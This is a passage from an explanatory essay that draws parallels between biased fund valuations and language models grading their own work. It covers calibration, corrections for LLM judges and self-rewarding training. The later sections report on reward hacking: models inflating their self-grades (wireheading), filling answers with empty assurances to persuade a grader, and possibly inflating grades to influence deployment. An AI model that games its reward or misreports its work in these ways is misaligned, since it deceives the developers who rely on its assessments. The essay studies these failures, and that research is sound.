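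Agreement between lenders would not prove that a value was right either, because they could all be slow to recognise bad news. Octus' *BDC Q425 Fair Value Change Analysis* identified 88 borrowers whose loans BDC managers marked down by more than 15% in the last quarter of 2025. Some of these borrowers may have deteriorated suddenly, while in other cases the managers may have put off a loss they should have reported earlier, and we can't distinguish these cases by the size of the cuts alone.

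BDO's *SEC Enforcement* (2026) describes an adviser that told investors the loan market was worsening but did not lower the prices at which it sold loans to funds it managed. The adviser made the loans itself and sold them at face value, less any remaining fee or discount. During this period, lenders began to demand much higher interest on new loans, which makes existing loans worth less. For example, a five-year loan that pays 8% is worth about $92 per $100 of face value if similar new loans pay 10%.

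The funds therefore risked overpaying their adviser, which was supposed to look after their interests. The adviser paid a $900,000 penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, according to Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Action Acts as Valuation Processes Reminder for Credit Funds*. It had already repaid the funds about $5.0 million plus interest after SEC examiners raised the problem.

*SEC probes private equity continuation vehicles amid surge in deals* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC is investigating valuations and conflicts of interest in continuation vehicles. In these deals, a private equity manager moves a company from an old fund to a new one it also runs, so the same firm is on both sides of the sale. In October, *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was examining how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks value private-credit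 loans. Investors have also accused some of Wall Street's biggest firms of inflating their values, according to DiMauro's *The worry hanging over private credit*. These inquiries and accusations show where people suspect a problem, but they don't yet establish how common it is.

### What predicts a distorted value?

Managers need some room for judgement to distort a value without obviously breaking a rule, but that room doesn't determine whether they value too high or too low. Among the shares that were hardest to trade, hedge fund advisers valued 6.28% of positions below the closing price and 3.71% above it. A wide range of defensible values makes both honest mistakes and deliberate distortion more likely.

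The direction of the errors seems to depend more on what decision is coming and who will use the valuation to make it. A weak private equity manager needs investors to commit to another fund, and a hedge fund adviser who reports to a database wants to attract new clients. Among advisers who did not report to a database, Cici and colleagues found no significant link between past performance and the direction of the errors. The evidence for deliberate distortion is still indirect, because an approaching fundraising decision also causes the hurried purchases that Huether describes.

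A model can be lenient even when it has nothing to gain, so a developer can't assume that its grades are reliable just because no decision depends on them. Successful fund managers seem to report cautiously because they expect to ask the same investors for money again. A model that grades a patch in a single conversation usually has no reputation to protect, so it may lack this restraint.

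## When does a biased self-assessment still carry information?

A biased self-assessment is still useful if the reader can work out how biased it is. If a fund manager always values holdings 10% too high, investors can divide by 1.1. Brown and colleagues believe that private equity investors see through much of the exaggeration. Correcting for it is harder when the exaggeration varies and the reader can't tell by how much.

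### A model of biased reporting

Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) model this idea mathematically with a manager and a stock market. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, derives the model's results step by step. In a simplified version, the manager knows what the firm is worth (v) and publishes a report (r) that may contain a bias (b), so r = v + b. Investors see only the report and set the share price at their best estimate of v.

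The manager gains x for every unit added to the price. A manager about to sell shares has a large x, while one who wants the firm to look weak, for example to get protection from imports, has a negative x. A bias of b also reduces the manager's payoff by cb²/2, perhaps through effort or legal risk, so doubling the bias quadruples the loss. Investors know c but not x itself, only its average and its variance (σx²), which measures how much motives differ. The variance of v (σv²) measures how unsure investors are about the firm's value before they see the report.

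Suppose the price rises by β for each unit added to the report. A little more bias then gains the manager βx per unit and costs cb per unit. The manager adds bias until the two are equal, which gives b = βx/c.

Investors know that a high report may come from a valuable firm or from a manager with a strong motive. Real value contributes σv² to the variation in reports, and bias contributes β²σx²/c². Investors respond to a report in proportion to the share of the variation that comes from real value:

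β = σv² ÷ (σv² + β²σx²/c²)

β appears on both sides because each party reacts to the other. The more investors trust reports, the more managers gain by inflating them, which gives investors a reason to trust them less. Only one value of β satisfies both parties. If σv² and c both equal 1, the results are:

| Variance of the motive (σx²) | Investors' response (β) | Uncertainty about value that remains (1 − β) |
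|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 61% |

In the top row, investors know the motive exactly. If x is 1, they know the manager has added 1, so they read a report of 3 as a value of 2 and lose no information. The manager bears the cost of the bias and gains nothing, but can't profitably stop, because investors would subtract 1 from an honest report too.

Now suppose that x is 1 on average but has a variance of 2. Investors subtract the average bias of 0.59 from the report of 3, then give the remaining 2.41 only 59% weight and arrive at a price of 1.42. The average bias is smaller than before, because exaggeration is less rewarding when investors are sceptical, but investors learn much less from the report. They can subtract a bias only if they know it, so the average size of a bias is a poor guide to how much information a report contains.

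Raising the penalty for bias helps because it reduces the differences between managers' biases. With a variance of 2, doubling c raises β from 0.59 to 0.77. Telling investors more about managers' motives should also help, and Zheng and Zou (2017) tested this prediction in *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports*. New American rules in 2006 made companies disclose more about executives' pay, but companies did not all have to comply at once. Share prices became more responsive to reported earnings at firms that had come under the rules, relative to firms that had not. The effect came mostly from profitable firms and was stronger where the rules changed most. Managers may also have reported more carefully once outsiders could see their pay, so investors' better understanding of motives may not explain the whole effect.

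The model assumes that investors know how motives typically vary and that a manager's bias does not depend on the firm's value. The second assumption fails if managers exaggerate more when business is bad.

### Three patterns of leniency

A model that grades its own work may have no motive, but its leniency poses the same problem for the reader. Take three patches whose true qualities are 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and suppose their authors grade them in one of three ways:

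| True quality | Even leniency | Leniency that varies between models | Leniency that grows as quality falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

If a model overrates all its outputs by the same amount, their order stays the same, but a fixed pass mark becomes unreliable. With two extra points on every score, a developer who wants only the best patch and merges anything rated 7 or more gets the middle one too. Raising the pass mark to 9 works only if the developer knows about the two extra points and the scale has room for them. On a scale that stops at 10, patches of true quality 8 and 9 would both score 10.

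In the next column, a different model wrote and graded each patch, and only the model that wrote the worst patch was lenient. It gave itself three extra points, which put its patch above the middle one. Subtracting the average leniency of one point from every score gives 6, 5 and 7, which is still the wrong order. This resembles the case of uncertain motives. The scores can still rank each model's own patches, but they can't be used to compare the models.

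If the model grows more lenient as quality falls, the patches stay in the same order, but the gap between the best and worst shrinks from four points to one. Khullar and colleagues found signs of this pattern in ratings of GPT-5's code, where failing patches gained more than passing ones. A developer who knew the exact pattern could restore the gap by multiplying each score's distance from 8 by four. But this would also turn half a point of random error into two points. If the model gave only whole marks, the middle patch would tie with one of the others, and no correction could separate them.

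### Do managers' choices inform investors?

Discretion can add information as well as bias. If a manager lowers the allowance for bad debts because a large customer has just recovered, investors learn something from the discretionary accrual that they do not learn from cash flow.

*The pricing of discretionary accruals* (Subramanyam, 1996) found that the stock market attaches value to these accruals on average, and that they predict firms' future profits and dividend changes. Managers seemed to smooth income widely, which made reported profits more persistent and easier to predict. A manager who expects a bad year to be temporary can use accruals to report a profit closer to the firm's normal level, which may predict next year's profit better than the bad result would.

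Subramanyam recognised that investors might be misled, since a market that took inflated profits at face value would also put a price on discretionary accruals. The link with future profits counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because investors could still overvalue accruals that are informative.

Xie (2001), in *The Mispricing of Abnormal Accruals*, found exactly that in 56,692 annual accounts of American firms from 1971 to 1992. Xie estimated how much of each part of this year's profit carries over into next year's, and how much share prices implied would carry over:

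| Part of profit | Carried over, per dollar | Implied by share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $0.73 | $0.67 |
| Normal accruals | $0.70 | $0.78 |
| Discretionary accruals | $0.57 | $0.69 |

A dollar of discretionary accruals was thus a weaker guide to next year's earnings than a dollar of cash, but still a useful one. Investors relied on it too much, although they could have learned from past accounts how much to discount it. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, investors make the best possible use of each report, but Xie's results suggest that real investors do not.

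More fundamentally, the managers' choices may not have provided the information at all. Bernard and Skinner (1996), in *What motivates managers' choice of discretionary accruals?*, objected that the Jones model systematically mismeasures discretionary accruals. Ordinary accruals that it wrongly counts as discretionary could predict future profits even if managers' judgement adds nothing. Xie still found overpricing after removing the effects of mergers and other major unusual events, but that doesn't show how much of the 57 cents came from managers' judgement.

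### Do models know when they are right?

A model can estimate how likely each of its answers is to be correct, and researchers can compare these self-assessments with the answer key. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct should be correct.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models answer questions and then judge whether their answers were true, using the probability a model gave to "true" as its confidence. The largest model was reasonably well calibrated after seeing 20 examples of such judgements. Without examples, calibration was poor, and typical answers got a probability near 50%. Models also tended to rate their own answers as more plausible, and all of them were better at sorting smaller models' answers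 into right and wrong.

A correction that works for one task may not work for another. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, the largest model separated the trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. When the task was to predict the missing word in a passage, its AUROC was only 0.61, and it greatly underestimated how often it would be right. Training that included this task raised that AUROC to 0.85.

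Errors in confidence are easy to correct when a model exaggerates consistently. Further training on human feedback left the models badly calibrated, but a single adjustment that spread their probabilities more evenly largely fixed this on three tests.

Many recent studies ask models to state their confidence as a number, which any user can also do. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some written so that only someone who had been in a particular place could know the answer. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. A model that says 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If it believes it has a 70% chance of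 being right, its expected score is 0.21 if it says so and 0.30 if it claims to be certain.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, where lower is better. Both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's older models. The Brier score also rewards getting more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. But Claude Opus 4.6 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with fewer correct answers, and it was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

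Elsewhere, stated confidence has been almost useless. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a 2026 audit of language models, found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. One model, Gemma-3-4B, was right only 15.7% of the time. Stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points higher than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers while writing them. A model may therefore contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. It found that a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy could be read from models' internal activity, but that the pattern behind stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the internal activity so that stated confidence followed this estimate improved calibration.

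Coding agents are a harder test, because a patch can go wrong in many ways. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. A new agent built on the same model then read each patch, without running any tests, and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
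|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The overconfidence is the smaller problem here. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple rescaling based on outcomes cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 points to one. But rescaling doesn't change which patches get higher estimates, so the AUROC stays close to 0.5, the score for random guessing. If 35% of patches succeed, a reviewer that gave every patch a 35% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which ones to merge.

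Telling the reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so rescaling its original estimates would have had about the same effect. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches, and Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. With only 100 tasks, neither improvement was statistically significant. Favouritism doesn't explain the general overconfidence, since the models were also overconfident about patches by other companies' models.

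### Estimating leniency from a checked sample

A developer can estimate a model's leniency by checking a random sample of its grades against ground truth. Suppose an agent approves 600 of 1,000 patches it has written. The developer thoroughly tests another 200, chosen at random, and finds that 100 are sound and 100 are faulty. The agent approved 90 of the sound patches and 30 of the faulty ones. It therefore approved 60% when only 50% deserved it, so its leniency is 10 percentage points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the matching correction, counting an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0:

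Corrected rate = raw approval rate − average of (model's grade − true grade) in the checked sample

This gives 60% − 10% = 50%. The sample must be random, because a developer who checks only the patches that the agent rejected will never find the 30 faulty patches it approved.

The correction fails if the quality of the work changes. Suppose next month's tasks are harder and only 20% of the patches are sound. The agent still approves 90% of sound patches and 30% of faulty ones, so it approves 42% in total. Subtracting 10 points gives an estimate of 32%, which is much too high because there are now more faulty patches for the agent to approve.

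Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that allows for this. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of sound work it approves, here 0.9) and its specificity (the share of faulty work it rejects, here 0.7):

Corrected rate = (raw approval rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the harder month, this gives (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 20%, which is correct. A judge with these error rates also shrinks the gaps between models, even when it treats every model alike. It would give a model that is right 20% of the time a score of 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time a score of 84%, so a difference of 70 points becomes 42.

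A correction based on 200 patches is itself uncertain. In the first month's example, the true rate of 50% would come with these margins of error, at the usual 95% level:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Use the 200 checked patches and ignore the agent's grades | ±6.9 points |
| Subtract the average leniency | ±6.8 points |
| Correct for sensitivity and specificity | ±10.3 points |
| Give the agent's grades about half weight | ±5.7 points |

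The agent's 1,000 grades add very little to the 200 checks, and the correction that remains valid when quality changes gives a less precise estimate than the checks alone. Grades from a more accurate agent would help more. If the agent correctly graded 95% of sound patches and 95% of faulty ones, subtracting its average leniency would reduce the margin of error to 4.4 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. For this to happen, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad work must be at least about 85% accurate, even if it provides unlimited grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met their condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

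The last row of the table uses a refinement that *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes. The method uses the checked sample to estimate how much weight to give the model's grades, and it gives almost none to a useless judge's grades. With a large enough sample, the result is never less precise than an estimate from the checked items alone. It can be less precise when the sample is very small, so the paper's software requires at least 15 checked items.

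When leniency varies between models, correcting for it requires a separate sample for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a shared correction failed. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but grades from another model, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded the true difference.

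The reason is that Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Lee and colleagues' formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. This number is zero for a judge that approves right and wrong answers equally often, and dividing by a number near zero turns a small error into a large one. When Fiedler used a separate, weighted correction for each model, Gemma correctly came out ahead, but its 14.9-point lead was too large. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy on each model's answers before trusting any corrected comparison.

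*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a similar precaution. After correcting the scores, developers check whether the remaining errors average zero for each model. If they don't, developers should redo the correction or not report that model's level of quality. A model can still pass this check if its scores contain errors that cancel out, such as too much credit for bad patches and too little for good ones.

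### How a correction goes stale

A correction can stop working because the judge changes. Many developers use a judge hosted by another company, which may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled items and regularly having the current judge regrade some of them. The items and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, this method detected the change in all 60 runs. Li also tried a common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new result. It raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance to mistake noise for a shift.

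Fixed test items can't reveal a change in the work being judged. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people because it is given different cases. Suppose the agent in the earlier example starts making subtler mistakes and now approves half of its faulty patches. If 20% of its patches are sound, it approves 58% overall, and Lee and colleagues' formula, using the old error rates, estimates that 47% are sound. The formula can adjust for a larger share of faulty patches, but it assumes their faults are as easy to detect as before.

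Developers can detect this kind of change only by checking new work. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people review about 300 new items each week. If the judge's agreement with the majority falls too far below a typical human reviewer's, the developers revise its instructions. They also sample more of the newest items, where problems are most likely. This helps them catch changes early, but anyone using the sample to estimate average leniency would have to give those items less weight.

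When a model grades its own patches, an update can change both how it writes them and how it grades them. The old labelled patches then become a poor test because the new version didn't write them, and Khullar and colleagues' experiments showed that testing a model on another model's patches can miss its leniency toward its own. The developer has to check a fresh sample of patches written by the new version.

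## What happens when a model's own grade becomes its reward?

Training a model on its own grades often improves it at first, sometimes as much as training on correct answers would. But in many experiments, the grades then keep rising while the work gets worse. How soon this happens depends on how the model grades its work and how well it can check that kind of work.

### From a grade to an update

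In each round of training, the model writes several answers to the same question and grades them, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with high grades more likely. Many systems compare each grade with the average for that question. If four answers get 8, 6, 5 and 5, the average is 6, so the update makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely.

This comparison makes uniform leniency harmless. If the model adds two points to everything it writes, the grades become 10, 8, 7 and 7, and the update stays the same. A preference for its own answers over other models' answers has no effect either, because the model wrote all four. Leniency becomes dangerous when it differs between answers to the same question. Suppose the last answer is wrong but claims that every step is certain, and this claim earns it four extra points. It now has the highest grade,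 so the update makes such claims more likely.

A reviewer who is fooled once by a confident tone approves one bad answer, but when a model's own grade is its reward, training can make that tone a habit. Suppose 1% of a model's answers claim certainty, and each update raises the odds of such a claim by 5%. After 100 updates, 57% of answers claim certainty, and after 200, more than 99% do. If the model gave each of these answers four extra points, they would have raised the average grade before training by only 0.04, so an audit of the grades could easily have missed the problem.

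### The first systems

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless using a model's judgements instead of people's. People wrote a short list of principles, and the model used them to criticise and compare answers. The resulting assistant explained its objections to harmful requests rather than evading them, and the researchers could revise their aims without collecting new human labels. They still used human feedback to make the assistant helpful.

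In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a model's own grades to train it. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and graded each answer out of five three times, and the researchers averaged the three grades. Training made the highest-graded answer more likely relative to the lowest-graded one, and the improved model repeated the process.

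After the initial training on examples, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.94% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions. One round of self-graded training raised this to 15.38%, and a second raised it to 20.44%. The model also became better at grading. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so the measured improvement did not depend on the model's own grades, although the two models may favor similar answers. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the training mainly helped it use its existing knowledge.

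### When checking is easier than producing

A model can learn from its own grades only if it can tell its better answers from its worse ones. This is plausible when checking is easier than producing. Solving a sudoku puzzle takes some searching, for example, but checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated digits. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the advantage as the generation-verification gap:

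Gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps after checking − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right. It checks them all and keeps 50, of which 30 are right. The answers it keeps are 60% accurate, compared with 40% for the full set, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A model that approves everything has a gap of zero, however good its answers are.

Song and colleagues found a large gap for small sudoku puzzles, but only in the largest models, and almost none for trivia:

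| Model | Task | Accuracy before checking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | Sudoku (4 × 4) | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen2 72B | Sudoku (4 × 4) | 8.8% | 17.0 points |
| Qwen2 7B | Trivia | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| Qwen2 72B | Trivia | 41.5% | 0.3 points |

Checking nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy at sudoku. The smaller model gained nothing, although the rules for checking a grid are simple, so how much checking helps depends on the model's abilities as well as on the task. In trivia, a model that doesn't know who won a prize usually can't tell whether its guess is right.

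Facts that a model has only half learned are a partial exception. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and with more training the two abilities usually converged. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The two models could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts, could recognise but not recall some better-documented ones, and could both recall and recognise the best documented.

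However, being able to recognise a correct answer doesn't help a model train itself if it never produces that answer. Davidson and colleagues also found that after they retrained models on a new answer, the models gave it but still accepted the old one as correct. This is a problem when facts change, because such a model would reward both answers when grading its own outputs.

Training also shrinks the gap. When Song and colleagues had models repeatedly learn from their own approved answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It took about as many rounds for a model with 72 billion parameters as for one with 7 billion. The models' answers also became less varied, and many attempts at a problem were less likely to include a correct one. Part of the smaller models' early improvement came from learning to present answers in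 the required format.

Self-checking can still work as a reward when answers are much easier to check than to find. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* using Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one only takes arithmetic. After around 200 training updates, the model's grades became less accurate as its answers began to exploit mistakes in its checking. The grades then recovered, and the model's real performance improved throughout. But an untuned base model succeeded with only one of two versions of the checking instructions, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

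### Rewarding agreement and confidence

Some training methods assume, without checking, that an answer is right if the model gives it often or confidently. In majority-vote training, which needs no answer key, the model attempts each problem many times. Attempts that reach the most common answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own grades as the reward, using 32 attempts per problem. The model's accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at about twice its level before training. On two of three training sets, it roughly matched the best result of training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of that method's final performance.

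Accuracy on DAPO peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward shot up. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which guaranteed that its answers agreed. Training on one of the other sets led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the problems. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early and using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak.

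Majority voting reinforces popular mistakes. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, more often than any other answer, and each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer. The wrong answer's share rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that when there are only two possible answers, training pushes the right answer's share towards 100% if it starts above 50% and towards zero if it starts below.

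He and colleagues saw the same thing when they rewarded a model for confidence while training it on one problem at a time. In 22 of 25 cases, the model became surer of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Whether training collapsed depended on the size of the training set and the starting model. In 600-step runs of majority-vote training by He and colleagues, sets of 32 or 128 problems were stable, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. They suspect that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. On the full DAPO set, even their most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a small Qwen model that had already learned from worked reasoning kept its rewards more than 80% accurate throughout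 the run.

Rewards for confidence fail in ways that follow from their formulas. One formula multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token in its answer. If every token had a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer would score 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003, so training favours very short answers. Another formula rewards low average uncertainty across the tokens, which a model can achieve by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. He and colleagues observed both failures. Rewards based on majority voting, or on how far the model's predictions are from an even spread over all possible tokens, deteriorated more slowly than these two.

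*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes later safeguards, including one that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. These safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Why wrong rewards can still teach

If majority voting only strengthens what a model already prefers, it is puzzling that accuracy improves on new problems. He et al. saw improvement even after training on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong.

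*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) suggests that an error in the reward does lasting damage only if many problems share it. Each update combines many problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Errors that push the weights in unrelated directions mostly cancel, while correct rewards tend to push in a common direction.

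To test this, they took Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers to maths problems and replaced some of the correct grades with wrong ones, either at random or according to answer length. The length rule marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. They then scored how closely the direction of the resulting update matched that of the update correct grades would produce. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means the update points away from the correct one. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

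| Source of the wrong grades | Share of grades that were wrong | Agreement with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Length rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Length rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

A grader that is wrong a fifth of the time may do almost no harm or may ruin the training, depending on whether its mistakes have something in common. Leniency towards a confident tone is a mistake that can recur across many grades, because the same tone can appear in answers to any question. A reward for the model's own confidence scored 0.90, which is a small deviation for one update but can add up if later updates deviate in the same direction.

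Majority voting and correct answers agreed in single updates, but majority voting worked less well as a reward over a whole run. Wilson and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 20 steps and tested it on 500 maths problems, taking the most common of 64 attempts as its answer. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when the training reward came from majority voting, and to 84.5% when it came from correct answers. Other researchers saw a collapse after hundreds of steps, but Wilson and colleagues did not train for that long.

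### Learning to persuade the grader

A model can also judge each answer directly. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had Qwen3-4B-Base solve GSM8K problems and then asked it, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the correct answers. Some of the rise may have come from learning the answer format, since a program could find the answer only if the model put it in a box.

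When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that logic allowed no other answer, or repeated the final answer over and over. Accuracy also peaked and then declined under two graders from other model families whose weights stayed fixed, so this can happen even when the grader doesn't change. Adding several other models to the grading panel did not prevent the collapse either.

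Revealing the correct answer to the grader on 1% of the problems largely prevented it. Accuracy slipped slightly at 1% and remained stable at 10%. The reward uses the logarithm of the grader's probability of "Yes", which may help explain why so few answers were enough. Persuasive wording that raises this probability from 90% to 99% adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the grader can see that the answer is wrong and the probability falls from 90% to 0.01%, the reward drops by about 9.1, more than 90 times the gain from persuasive wording.

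### When the model writes its own reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions. In the "control" condition, the true score set the reward and the model did not grade itself. In the "honest" condition, the model graded its answer, but the true score still set the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the reward was whatever grade the model gave itself, so it did not even need to persuade a grader. It was like a manager whose bonus depends on reported profit and who can report any figure.

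The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its true score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Its grades exceeded its true scores by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not. For film reviews, the excess was about 0.20 when self-grades set the reward and zero or below in the honest condition.

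Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the inflation, but the summaries' grades still looked far too high. Part of the remaining gap may come from the true score, ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score poorly, and a model asked for a grade won't necessarily predict its ROUGE score. This mismatch affects the comparison between the two conditions less, because both used the same grading prompt and true score.

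Africa and Ting also worked out when controlling the grade beats doing the task. They call such control wireheading, a term that comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food. Their proof needs three assumptions:

- Some action always produces the highest possible reward, which is 1.
- Honest work produces an average reward of at most r, which is less than 1.
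- The first action is available in every round.

Let r be the reward for a round of honest work, and γ the weight of a reward in the next round relative to one now. A model that controls its grade can give itself the maximum reward of 1 in every round, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − γ). A model that does honest work once and then controls its grade receives at most r + γ ÷ (1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r. If r is 0.8, one round of honesty reduces the total by at least 0.2, whatever the value of γ. Honest work now can't increase later rewards, because the model can already give itself the maximum in every later round.

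The proof predicts inflated grades but not bad work. A model that awards itself 1 receives the same reward whether its summary is excellent or nonsense. This fits Mistral's results in arithmetic, where it inflated its grades and still got about 75% of the answers right. Once every grade is 1, no answer scores above the average, so the updates no longer favour good work over bad.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best strategy, since training can reinforce only what a model tries. But undeserved high grades are easy to find by chance. When Song and colleagues asked models to grade their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common grade was 10 for every model. Africa and Ting used small models and a very simple form of manipulation in their experiments. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example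 to influence whether developers deploy it, but they did not test this.

### Tying the grade to something else

Recent systems often combine a model's own judgement with a source of reward that the model can't control. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model being trained grades its own medical answers against HealthBench's rubrics. This took fewer resources than using a separate grader and improved performance on hard cases, but the researchers tested it only on HealthBench. A rubric limits what the model can reward, though the model can still be lenient on vague criteria. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on HealthBench's criteria for communication than on those for accuracy, so training might improve the tone of answers more than their medical accuracy.

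*AudioRSI* (2026) describes a model that reasons about sound and compares its own lines of reasoning in pairs. Each line of reasoning gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the average is its self-critique reward. If the verdicts are consistent, these rewards always average 0.5 across the group, so the model can't raise all its grades at once. The system adds the self-critique reward to a reward for the final outcome, with equal weight. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a wrong answer that wins every comparison can at most match the total reward of a correct answer that loses every comparison.

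*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. The paper warns that such a model can learn to insert praise for its own predictions, which raises a judge model's score without making the predictions more accurate. Part of the reward therefore comes from fixed rules that check whether the content is correct, and praise can't affect that part.

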